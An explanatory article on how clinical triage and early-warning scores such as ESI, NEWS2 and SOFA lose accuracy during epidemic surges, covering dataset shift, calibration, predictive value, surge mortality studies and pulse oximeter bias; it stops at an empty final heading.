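# Clinical triage scores in epidemic surges: how changing patient populations affect them, and the safeguards hospitals use

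## Triage, risk scores and what a surge does to a hospital

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, or by expected benefit, when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Clinicians have always triaged by judgement, and many hospitals now support that judgement with a risk score, a number that staff or software compute from patient data (pulse, blood pressure, age, laboratory results) to rank patients or to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death. Designers build these scores mostly from the records of patients treated in ordinary years. In an epidemic surge, demand exceeds what a hospital's usual staff, beds or equipment can handle. The mix of patients changes, staff measure and treat them differently, and a score that was accurate the year before may no longer be accurate. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from COVID-19.

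Hospitals use scores in three decisions. A nurse at the emergency department door decides which patient a doctor should see first. Ward staff decide which inpatients need closer watching. In an extreme shortage, a triage team decides who gets an intensive care bed or a ventilator. Mass-casualty triage, the rapid sorting of the injured at the scene of a disaster, is a separate practice with its own rules.

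### At the emergency department door

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, 1 being the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* puts its use at 94% of departments. The nurse adds nothing up, but answers four questions in order:

- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
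- Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the patient need before leaving the department? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. All laboratory tests together count as one resource and an X-ray as another; tablets and bedside tests do not count.
- Are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

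Levels 3 to 5 are therefore based on a forecast of what the department will do, so they depend on its usual practice. If doctors start ordering a blood test and a chest X-ray for everyone with a fever, a feverish patient who would previously have been assigned level 5 is assigned level 3 without being any sicker. The index also sets no maximum wait, unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

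It is hard to predict at triage what care a patient will need. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Nurses put 61% of patients in level 3. By the study's definitions, the assigned level was too urgent in 29% of visits and not urgent enough in 3%. Of the patients who needed critical interventions, nurses had placed 66% in levels 1 or 2. The study judged these decisions using information that nurses did not have at triage, so the figures reflect the difficulty of the task as much as any error by the nurses. They also predate the fifth edition of the handbook, which puts more weight on abnormal vital signs.

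### On the ward

Admitted patients need repeated measurements to show whether they are getting worse. Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score, whose second version, NEWS2, comes from the Royal College of Physicians (2017). Nurses record breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 more, so the total ranges from 0 to 20.

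A hypothetical patient with pneumonia is alert and has a normal pulse and temperature. The points table in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* gives her 2 points for 22 breaths a minute, 2 for an oxygen saturation of 93%, 2 for being on oxygen and 1 for a systolic pressure of 105, for a total score of 7.

Staff act on the score when it reaches a threshold, the level at which an alert fires or a decision changes. A nurse should assess a patient who scores 1 to 4, and a doctor or an acute team nurse should urgently review one who scores 5 or 6. At 7, a team with critical care skills should come at once, and will usually move the patient to a unit that provides closer care. Two fewer breaths a minute would have lowered this patient's score from 7 to 5. The college tells staff to escalate whenever a patient worries them, whatever the score, and advises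 against using NEWS2 for children under 16 or in pregnancy.

Choosing a threshold is partly a decision about workload. Under the original 2012 rules, 3 points on any single measurement counted the same as a total score of 5. The Royal College of Physicians dropped this rule after an analysis found that escalating care on a single 3 would increase workload by 40% but detection of bad outcomes by only 3%.

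Other ward tools run inside the electronic health record. Sepsis alerts look for signs of organ failure brought on by infection, and deterioration indices recompute each inpatient's risk as new results arrive. Some are simple rules. Others are machine-learned models, whose developers let a computer find the weights that best reproduce what happened to past patients. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, might look like this (the weights are invented):

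z = −9.2 + 0.15 × breaths per minute + 0.05 × age + 0.5 × blood lactate

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 70-year-old who breathes 22 times a minute and has a lactate of 2 gets z = −1.4, a risk of about 20%. A 40-year-old with the same readings has a risk of about 5%. NEWS2 would give both patients the same score because it ignores age. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees or a neural network, but they still output a number between 0 and 1, for which the hospital must choose a threshold. The constant in the weighted sum, −9.2, sets the overall level of risk, and developers fit it to how often the outcome occurred among their own past patients.

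### Intensive care in a shortage

Disaster planners in the United States distinguish three levels of surge care. Under conventional care, a hospital may be full, but it works with its usual rooms, staff and supplies. Under contingency care, it makes changes such as turning recovery rooms into intensive care beds, and patients still get care that is about as good as usual. Under crisis care, the hospital can no longer maintain that standard, and some patients may go without treatment they would normally receive. The official rules for crisis care are called crisis standards of care. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that under all such rules in the United States, hospitals should abandon first come, first served once intensive care is overwhelmed and favour the patients most likely to survive.

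To estimate who that is, the rules use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 1994 consensus meeting whose members wanted to describe organ failure over time, not to predict outcomes. Staff score the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and nervous system from 0 to 4 each, using the worst value in 24 hours, and add the scores for a total of 0 to 24. For example, a hypothetical patient on a ventilator has a ratio of blood oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen of 150 (a healthy figure is above 400), which scores 3. A low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that supports blood pressure, scores another 3, and a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dl, a sign of failing kidneys, scores 2. If the other organs are normal, the total is 8.

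Crisis standards then sort totals into priority tiers. Miller and colleagues compared three widely imitated systems, which draw the lines in different places:

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| 2 | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| 4 | 12 or more | no such tier | 15 or more |

The patient with a score of 8 is in the top tier in Maryland and the second tier in New York and Pennsylvania, though the Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also take chronic illness into account. The total depends on treatment as well as illness, because the lung scale reserves 3 and 4 for patients on respiratory support. If the same patient were still waiting for that support, the lungs would score 2, the total would be 7, and the patient would move up to the top tier in New York. Sedation also complicates scoring because clinicians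 cannot test a sedated patient's alertness, and Lambden and colleagues call the nervous system component the least accurately measured of the six. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* describes an update that keeps the six organs but revises the thresholds. There is dispute over whether SOFA predicts death well enough to be used for rationing.

### What it means for a score to be accurate

A risk score can be accurate in some ways but not others. On a ward of 100 patients, 10 of whom will deteriorate, one model might estimate every patient's risk correctly while another estimates exactly double the true risk.

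| Group | Patients | Will deteriorate | Correct model | Doubled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50 | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Middle risk | 30 | 3 | 10% | 20% |
| High risk | 20 | 6 | 30% | 60% |

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Its usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random patient who has the outcome scores higher than a random one who does not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 10 patients who deteriorate with each of the 90 who do not gives 900 pairs. The patient who deteriorates has the higher score in 710 of them, counting each tie as half a pair. The AUROC is 0.79 for both models, because doubling every score does not change the order. Both models rank the three groups correctly by risk, but neither reaches an AUROC of 1 because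 14 of the 20 high-risk patients do not deteriorate, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the six who do.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. When the correct model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, 30% of them deteriorate. The doubled model is miscalibrated because it predicts 20 deteriorations on the ward when 10 occur.

The doubling does not change patients' order in a queue, but it matters once a threshold is in place. Suppose staff review everyone with a stated risk of 20% or more. The correct model flags 20 patients, of whom 6 deteriorate, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 30%. The doubled model flags 50, of whom 9 deteriorate, for a PPV of 18%. Staff make 30 more visits to find 3 more patients who deteriorate, which may be worthwhile on a quiet day but impossible in a surge. Raising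 the threshold to 40% would restore the original alerts, but someone would first have to notice the doubling. A triage team could also refuse a patient a bed because it took an inflated 60% risk of death as accurate.

Research on machine-learned triage provides more evidence on how well models rank patients by risk than on calibration. In a systematic review, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and got an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. They also found weak reporting of calibration and little testing outside the hospitals that built the models. They caution that a good AUROC does not show that a model beats ordinary triage at the thresholds clinicians use.

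PPV also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined about 100,000 admissions to a Birmingham hospital in 2018 and 2019. It checked whether each patient's first NEWS2 of the day was followed by death or intensive care admission within 24 hours, excluding patients with a decision against resuscitation. The AUROC was 0.78, almost the same as on the invented ward. But the outcome followed only 0.22% of scores, compared with 10% on the invented ward, and the PPV at a threshold of 5 was 1.9%. Staff would have had to review 52 patients to find one who died or went to intensive care, and would still have missed 54% of such cases. Raising the threshold to 7 would have cut the reviews to 25 per case found but identified only 26% of cases, while lowering it to 3 would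 have identified 66% but required 141 reviews per case found.

### What changes in a surge

A surge of one disease changes which patients arrive, but it can come with fewer patients overall. At the departments that Sax and colleagues studied, visits fell from 1.16 million in 2019 to 0.97 million in 2020. The share of visits assigned too urgent a triage level fell from 28.7% to 25.7%, while the share assigned too low a level barely changed. The researchers could not determine how much of this came from patient numbers, sicker patients or new procedures, which all changed together.

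Hospitals also cancel elective care, meaning planned operations and other treatment that can wait. Of the Birmingham admissions with a recorded NEWS2, 46% were elective. Without those patients, the wards hold a different population, even if the emergency patients have not changed.

Staff fall ill or move to unfamiliar units just as alerts multiply. Pankhurst and colleagues estimated that spending an hour on every NEWS2 of 5 or more would have taken 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 occupied beds before the pandemic. Responding only to the first score of each day would have taken 1.1. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how some hospitals reduce this work by letting senior nurses cancel an alert, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. But experienced nurses are hard to spare in a surge. Short-staffed wards may also take vital signs less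 often, so scores are based on older readings.

Changes in testing and treatment alter a score's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. A blood test that doctors once ordered only for patients who worried them may become routine for every admission, so having a result no longer suggests that a doctor was worried. Once doctors learn which drugs work against a new disease, a patient may face a lower risk than someone who arrived with the same readings in the first wave. Statisticians use the term "dataset shift" for all such differences between a model's original data and its current data.

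Finally, a hospital short of beds sends home people it would once have admitted, so the patients on its wards are sicker. The shortage also affects the outcome that researchers use to judge a score. Of the 715 events in the Birmingham data, 561 were admissions to intensive care and 154 were deaths, so NEWS2 was mostly predicting doctors' decisions to move patients to intensive care. When intensive care is full, an equally sick patient stays on the ward, and a NEWS2 alert for that patient counts as false unless the patient dies within the day.

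## Why a changed patient population alters a score's accuracy

Statisticians describe a patient population with two letters. The letter x stands for everything a score receives about a patient, such as pulse, age and laboratory results. The letter y stands for the outcome, and is 1 if the patient deteriorates or dies and 0 if not. P(x, y) is the share of patients with each combination of readings and outcome, and it splits into a product in two ways:

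P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of patients who arrive, and P(y|x), "the probability of y given x", is the risk of the outcome for a patient with those readings. P(y) is the prevalence of the outcome, or how common it is, and P(x|y) is the spread of readings among patients who have the outcome and among those who do not. On the invented ward of 100 patients, P(x) was 50% low-risk, 30% middle-risk and 20% high-risk, and P(y|x) was 2%, 10% and 30% for those groups. The same ward can also be described using P(y) and P(x|y). 10% of its patients deteriorated, and of those, 10% were low-risk, 30% middle-risk and 60% high-risk.

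In a case-mix shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, more old people arrive, but an old person with given readings is in no more danger than before. In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, so more patients have the disease, but it presents as it did before. In a concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, for instance because a new drug lowers the risk for patients with the same readings. Measurement shift involves a third variable, s, the patient's true condition, on which the recorded readings depend through P(x|s). When a hospital changes its devices or testing habits, P(x|s) changes even if the patients and their risks do not.

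Prevalence can also rise under a case-mix shift, since a sicker mix of patients has more bad outcomes. But a case-mix shift leaves the risk at given readings unchanged, while a prevalence shift leaves unchanged the distribution of readings among patients with a given outcome. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) calls the first "covariate shift", a change in P(x) alone, and the second "prior probability shift", a change in P(y) alone.

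The measures of accuracy respond differently because they depend on different terms. The AUROC compares the scores of patients who have the outcome with the scores of those who do not, so it depends only on P(x|y). Calibration compares stated and observed risk among patients with the same score, so it depends on P(y|x). In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) therefore proves that a change in P(y) alone does not change the AUROC, and that a change in P(x) alone leaves a perfectly calibrated model perfectly calibrated. The number of alerts depends only on P(x), because the software issues an alert whenever a patient's readings pass the threshold, regardless of the outcome. PPV depends on which patients pass the threshold and on their risk.

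| Shift | AUROC | Calibration | PPV | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-mix | Usually changes | Holds if the model was right for every kind of patient | Can change | Usually changes |
| Prevalence | Holds | Fails | Moves with prevalence | Moves with prevalence, but less than in proportion |
| Concept | Can hold or change | Fails | Usually changes | Holds |
| Measurement | Can hold or change | Usually fails | Usually changes | Usually changes |

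### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose the hospital cancels planned operations, the 50 low-risk patients on the invented ward go home, and twice as many emergency patients take their place. The ward now holds 60 middle-risk and 40 high-risk patients. At the old risks of 10% and 30%, 18 of them will deteriorate, as the correct model predicts. At a threshold of 20%, it flags 40 patients instead of 20, with the same PPV of 30%. But the AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.66 because it no longer includes the easy comparisons between high-risk and low-risk patients. A manager who watched only the AUROC would conclude that the model had broken, even though its predicted probabilities were all still correct.

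This reassuring result depends on the model having been accurate for every kind of patient. A simple model may fit well only where its developers had plenty of data. If the risk of death climbs steeply after 80 but the model adds the same amount for every year of age, the error hardly matters until patients over 80 fill the ward. Dockès and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train models to predict whether participants smoked. The predictions for older people got worse when the training data came from younger people. A flexible model made of many decision trees did better than a linear one with or without the change in age, so choosing a simple model does not prevent the problem. No method can recover the risk of patients who were missing from the data altogether, as they point out with the example of a heart failure model trained only on men.

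A score can also become less accurate when patients change in a way it does not record. NEWS2 does not include age, so if a surge brings older patients, the average risk at a NEWS2 of 5 rises, even though no patient is in more danger than a similar patient was a year earlier. The probability of the outcome given the score's inputs, P(y|x), has therefore changed. Whether a shift counts as case-mix or concept shift depends partly on what the score records.

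### When the outcome becomes more or less common

A score's sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. For example, a hospital might apply a score with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85% to 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence.

| | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence | 40% prevalence |
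|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 30 | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | about 143 | 120 | 90 |
| All flagged | about 173 | 240 | 330 |
| PPV | 17% | 50% | 73% |
| Missed | 20 | 80 | 160 |

The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence drops from 20% to 5%, the number of true cases falls by three quarters but the number of alerts falls by only 28%, because the score would still flag 150 of the 1,000 patients even if there were no cases. Nurses would find one alert in six useful, down from one in two, even though the score's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC had not changed. If prevalence instead rose from 20% to 40%, a larger share of alerts would be correct, but the score would miss twice as many cases.

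Calibration fails at the same time. Suppose the score is a model that predicts an average risk of 50% for the patients it flags, which is correct at 20% prevalence. At 5% prevalence it still predicts 50%, but the true figure is 17%. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

van Amsterdam ties the kind of shift to what a score predicts. In diagnosis the disease causes the readings: pneumonia causes fever. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing what it does to the body, so discrimination should hold and calibration should fail. In prognosis the patient's present state helps to cause the later outcome, and a new mix of patients should leave calibration intact while discrimination moves. To test this, van Amsterdam reused a review of cardiovascular prediction models, with 1,170 validations of 342 models. The change in AUROC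 between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. The direction fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration.

Ward scores in an epidemic are prognostic, but they don't fully fit the prognostic case, because the infection both speeds up a patient's breathing and raises the risk of death in other ways, such as blood clots, that vital signs may not show. If the share of infected patients changes, the mix of vital signs changes, and so does the risk of death for patients with the same vital signs. Van Amsterdam treats a common cause like this as a separate case, in which neither calibration nor discrimination is guaranteed to stay the same.

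### Why sensitivity and specificity move as well

The 1,000-patient example keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in real hospitals they usually change. Sensitivity is an average over all patients with the outcome, some obviously ill and some not. Suppose that of 200 patients who will deteriorate, 100 arrive visibly ill and the score flags 80% of them, while the other 100 have milder signs and it flags 40%. Sensitivity is then 60%. If a surge brings 150 of the visibly ill and 50 of the others, the same score's sensitivity rises to 70%.

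Specificity likewise depends on the mix of patients who will be fine. In ordinary times, many of them have a broken wrist or a planned operation and normal vital signs. In a respiratory epidemic, many have a fever and fast breathing but still recover. If prevalence stays at 20% but specificity falls from 85% to 70% as sensitivity rises from 60% to 70%, the score flags 380 of the 1,000 patients instead of 240, and PPV drops from 50% to 37%.

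Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect. Van Amsterdam notes that systematic reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which would not happen if only prevalence changed. The formula for positive predictive value is always true, but anyone who uses it with last year's sensitivity and specificity to forecast that value in a surge assumes that the new patients are ill in the same way as the old ones.

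### When the same patient faces a different risk

Conditions in the hospital, like a new drug or a new variant of the disease, can change the risk to a patient with a given set of readings. For example, a patient whose ventilator alarm goes unanswered for ten minutes is in more danger than one with the same readings and a nurse at the bedside.

The largest body of evidence on hospital load comes from the United States. In *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 144,116 adults admitted to those hospitals with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They calculated a monthly surge index for each hospital. They counted each COVID-19 ward patient once, each one in intensive care or on non-invasive ventilation twice, and each one on a mechanical ventilator five times, then multiplied the total by 10 and divided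 it by the hospital's pre-pandemic bed count. A 200-bed hospital that admits 40 COVID-19 patients to wards, 10 to intensive care and 6 who need mechanical ventilators in a month has an index of 4.5.

Overall, 17.6% of the patients died or went to hospice care. Kadri and colleagues compared the odds of this outcome, adjusted for differences between patients, with the odds in the less loaded half of hospital-months:

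| Surge index percentile | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 75th | 1.11 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 | 1.12 to 1.38 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 | 1.27 to 1.60 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 | 1.41 to 1.80 |
| Above 99th | 2.00 | 1.69 to 2.38 |

Doubled odds would raise a patient's risk from 15% to about 26%. The researchers estimated that 5,868 deaths, or 23.2% of the total, were potentially attributable to strained hospitals. 2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals* (2024) reports that a later study of the Delta wave put the share at 21.5% and found no difference between types of hospital.

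If load doubled every patient's odds of deteriorating on the invented ward, about 17 patients would deteriorate, but the previously correct model would still predict 10. It would flag the same 20 patients, and its AUROC would stay at 0.79. Its PPV would rise from 30% to 46%, which looks like an improvement. Hospitals could detect the error only by comparing the number of patients who deteriorated with the number predicted.

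These are observational studies, and Kadri and colleagues name residual confounding as their limitation. Overloaded hospitals may have turned away milder cases, so that their patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. The index also counts each ventilated patient five times, so a hospital with sicker patients gets a higher index even if it has no more patients. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths* reports that from March to May, 4.3% of patients in the most heavily loaded hospitals needed a breathing tube at admission, against 10% in hospitals without a surge. That makes it less likely that the loaded hospitals just had worse cases, though doctors short of ventilators may have waited longer to use them.

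Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, had better measurements of illness at admission for 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They adjusted for a version of APACHE, a severity score that uses vital signs and laboratory results. For intensive care patients, the hazard of death was 2.35 times as high when COVID-19 patients outnumbered the unit's usual beds as when they filled a quarter of those beds or less. The association therefore persists after a fuller adjustment, but the most crowded group included only 35 intensive care patients, and the confidence interval runs from 1.25 to 4.39. On general wards, the hazard of death did not rise steadily with load.

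The effect of load also differed by disease. McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, applied the same surge index in Alberta and Ontario. COVID-19 patients' odds of death within 30 days were 1.80 times as high in the most loaded 1% of hospital-months as in the least loaded three quarters. Mortality did not change significantly with load among patients without the virus who had heart failure, lung disease, urinary infection, stroke or acute coronary disease. The researchers suggest that Canadian hospitals were used to running nearly full, at 92% occupancy in 2019 against 64% in the United States. Selection may also have played a part, since patients admitted with these five conditions during heavy surges were younger and had fewer chronic illnesses, yet needed more intensive care. The researchers had no vital signs or laboratory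 results to compare these patients further. If the difference between diseases is real, raising every predicted risk by the same factor in a surge would correct the model for COVID-19 patients but make it less accurate for the others.

The added risk can also disappear after a surge. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* found that, in a large academic health system, the adjusted odds of death were 2.64 times as high during the winter surge of 2020 as before it. The odds then returned to their earlier level, so by spring a model refitted at the peak would have overestimated the risk of death.

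### When the readings change and the patients do not

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger, shines two beams of light through it and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each beam the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Arterial blood samples are more accurate but require a needle. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in 1,216 COVID-19 patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, using 32,282 pairs of readings taken within ten minutes of each other. Relative to White patients, the oximeter overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 1.7 percentage points in Asian patients, 1.2 in Black patients and 1.1 in non-Black Hispanic patients. In 17.2% of White patients, and between 28% and 31% of patients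 in each of the other groups, the oximeter showed 92% to 96% at least once when true saturation was below 88%.

A difference of one percentage point in measured oxygen saturation can change how staff respond. The hypothetical pneumonia patient with a NEWS2 of 7 got 2 of her points for a saturation of 93%. If the oximeter had read 94%, she would have gotten 1 point instead, for a total of 6, and the critical care team would not have come.

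Fawzy and colleagues also examined whether oximeter errors affected how staff recognised eligibility for treatment. At these hospitals, patients qualified for certain COVID-19 treatments once their oximeter showed 94% or less or they started on oxygen. Among 1,903 patients whose true saturation had probably fallen that low earlier, staff never recognised 451 as eligible, and 55% of those were Black. Among patients who were recognised, the median delay was an hour longer for Black patients than for White patients. This part of the study estimated true saturation with a statistical model instead of measuring it in blood samples, a weakness the same group acknowledges in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*. That follow-up used 24,504 patients with paired measurements and again found delays for Black patients, according to U.S. Medicine's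 *Study Questions Accuracy of Pulse Oximeter Measurements*.

The device's error is a bias that existed long before COVID-19, and it becomes a shift when the patient population changes. CIDRAP reports that in the most heavily loaded US hospitals, Hispanic patients made up 18% of COVID-19 cases from March to May 2020 and 65% from June to August. A score that relied on oximeter readings would have understated the risk of a much larger share of its patients in the summer, even with the same devices and formula. Because the error differs between groups, it also ranks patients in the wrong order, which a uniform error would not do.

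Changes in testing habits cause measurement shift even when no device is faulty. Whether staff ordered a test, and how soon they repeated it, can help predict an outcome, and Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that developers often use this information. Suppose that in a normal year doctors order a lactate test for the 200 of 1,000 patients who worry them. Of those 200, 40 deteriorate, as do 20 of the other 800. A model that uses only the presence of a test gives tested patients a 20% risk and the rest 2.5%. If the hospital then starts to test everyone, the model gives all 1,000 patients a 20% risk, so it predicts 200 deteriorations where 60 occur and no longer distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones. In a short-staffed hospital that tests less, the model instead underestimates the risk of sick patients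 who weren't tested.

Leaving the pattern of testing out of a model, a seemingly obvious precaution, may make its predictions less reliable when that pattern changes. Jeanselme and colleagues trained models on intensive care patients who arrived on weekdays and tested them on patients who arrived at weekends, when staff order tests differently. They report that predictions transferred less well to the weekend patients when the pattern was left out. The change from weekday to weekend is mild, though, so the result may not carry over to a hospital that rewrites its testing rules in a week.

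### Alerts that prevent what they predict

None of these calculations includes the score's effect on outcomes. Hospitals use scores to prompt staff to intervene, and when those interventions succeed, the score looks less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence, the score flags 240 patients, of whom 120 would deteriorate without intervention. If staff prevent half of those deteriorations, 60 flagged and 80 unflagged patients still deteriorate. The apparent PPV is then 25% instead of 50%, and the apparent sensitivity is 43% instead of 60%.

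In a surge, staff may be too busy to respond as effectively. If they prevent only a quarter of the deteriorations among flagged patients, the apparent PPV rises to 37.5% and the apparent sensitivity to 53%, so the score seems to improve as care gets worse. A developer who retrains a model on such records has a related problem. The records include many patients who had alarming readings but did well, and they don't show that these patients did well because staff responded.

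The bias runs in the opposite direction when the outcome is a response to the alert. If researchers count a move to intensive care as deterioration, an alert that prompts the move will be counted as correct. A silent trial avoids both problems because the software scores current patients but hides the results from the staff treating them, so the scores cannot affect care.

### Thresholds when staff and beds run short

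A threshold can be wrong even when every probability is right, because it also depends on what an intervention costs. Let B be the benefit of reviewing a patient who would otherwise deteriorate, and C the cost of reviewing one who would not. For a patient with risk p, a review is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a needed review is 19 times the harm of an unneeded one, the risk threshold for review is 1/20, or 5%. On the original invented ward, staff would review 50 patients and find 9 of the 10 who deteriorate. In a shortage, an hour spent with one patient is taken from another patient's care. If this raises the harm of an unneeded review fivefold, the threshold becomes 5/24, about 21%. Staff then review 20 patients and find 6 of the 10, even though the patients, their risks and the model haven't changed.

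Staff who work down a list from the highest score until time runs out don't need a threshold, and van Amsterdam writes that the usefulness of a model for emergency department triage depends mostly on its discrimination.

Even a score that ranks patients correctly and estimates their risk of death accurately is not enough to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, because it doesn't measure how much the bed would help each patient. Suppose one patient has a 60% risk of dying without the bed and 55% with it, and another has 30% without it and 10% with it. The bed improves the first patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and the second's by 20, so giving it to the sicker patient would be the wrong choice if the aim is to save lives. Favouring the patient with the lowest risk could also be wrong, because the bed might go to somebody with a 3% risk who would almost certainly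 live without it. To choose well, a triage team would need to know each patient's risk of death both with and without the bed, and a single risk score provides at most one of these.

### Which shift dominates

Theory predicts the effect of each kind of shift, but real surges combine several, and theory doesn't show in advance which will dominate. At the Veterans Affairs hospitals, 25.0% of the COVID-19 patients who tested positive in April 2020 died, compared with 12.8% of those who tested positive in August. The August patients were less ill at admission. After Bravata and colleagues adjusted for this and many other factors, the hazard of death was only about a sixth lower in August than in April. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a milder mix of patients rather than better treatment. However, the adjustment included whether patients were on a ventilator, which is partly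 a doctor's decision, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of better treatment.

Shifts can also cancel each other out. If a new drug halved the odds of death while overcrowding doubled them in some hospitals, a model from the previous year would look well calibrated in the crowded hospitals but overstate the risk in the others.

Changes in the measures of accuracy can help explain why a score performs differently. Van Amsterdam argues that a model passes a harder test when only its AUROC or only its calibration holds than when both do, because both may hold only because the two groups of patients were alike. When both change, several explanations are possible. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, had this difficulty with a model that predicts which emergency patients a Southampton hospital will admit. When COVID-19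 arrived, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Average precision, which summarises PPV across all thresholds, rose because the hospital was admitting a larger share of the patients who came. Those patients were also older, and nurses recorded vital signs for more of them. The researchers could not determine whether the AUROC fell because more patients were of kinds the model had always handled badly or because the link between readings and admission had changed.

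## Studies that ran unchanged models on later patients

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these shifts by running a model, with its weights and threshold unchanged, on the records of patients who came to the same hospitals later. They then compare its accuracy in the two periods. Statisticians call this temporal validation. It needs only existing records, so it puts no patient at risk.

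The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number the model predicted. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of death, it predicts 20 deaths, and if 10 die, the ratio is 0.5. Some studies also report a calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low ones too low.

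### Drift in ordinary years

Models lose calibration even without an epidemic. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) tested seven models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. The researchers built the models on data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then ran each one on the next nine years of patients. Discrimination stayed stable, but all seven models overpredicted risk. The error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learned ones.

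*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives some of the figures behind this result. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% would have had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81 by the end. Patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would tend to raise predictions while the true rate fell.

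The same paper describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in 2001, and 4.1% did. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37. A model that fails in a surge may therefore have been losing accuracy gradually beforehand, and a study that compares one period before the surge with one period after cannot separate that gradual decline from the effect of the surge.

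### Fewer deaths, similar ranking

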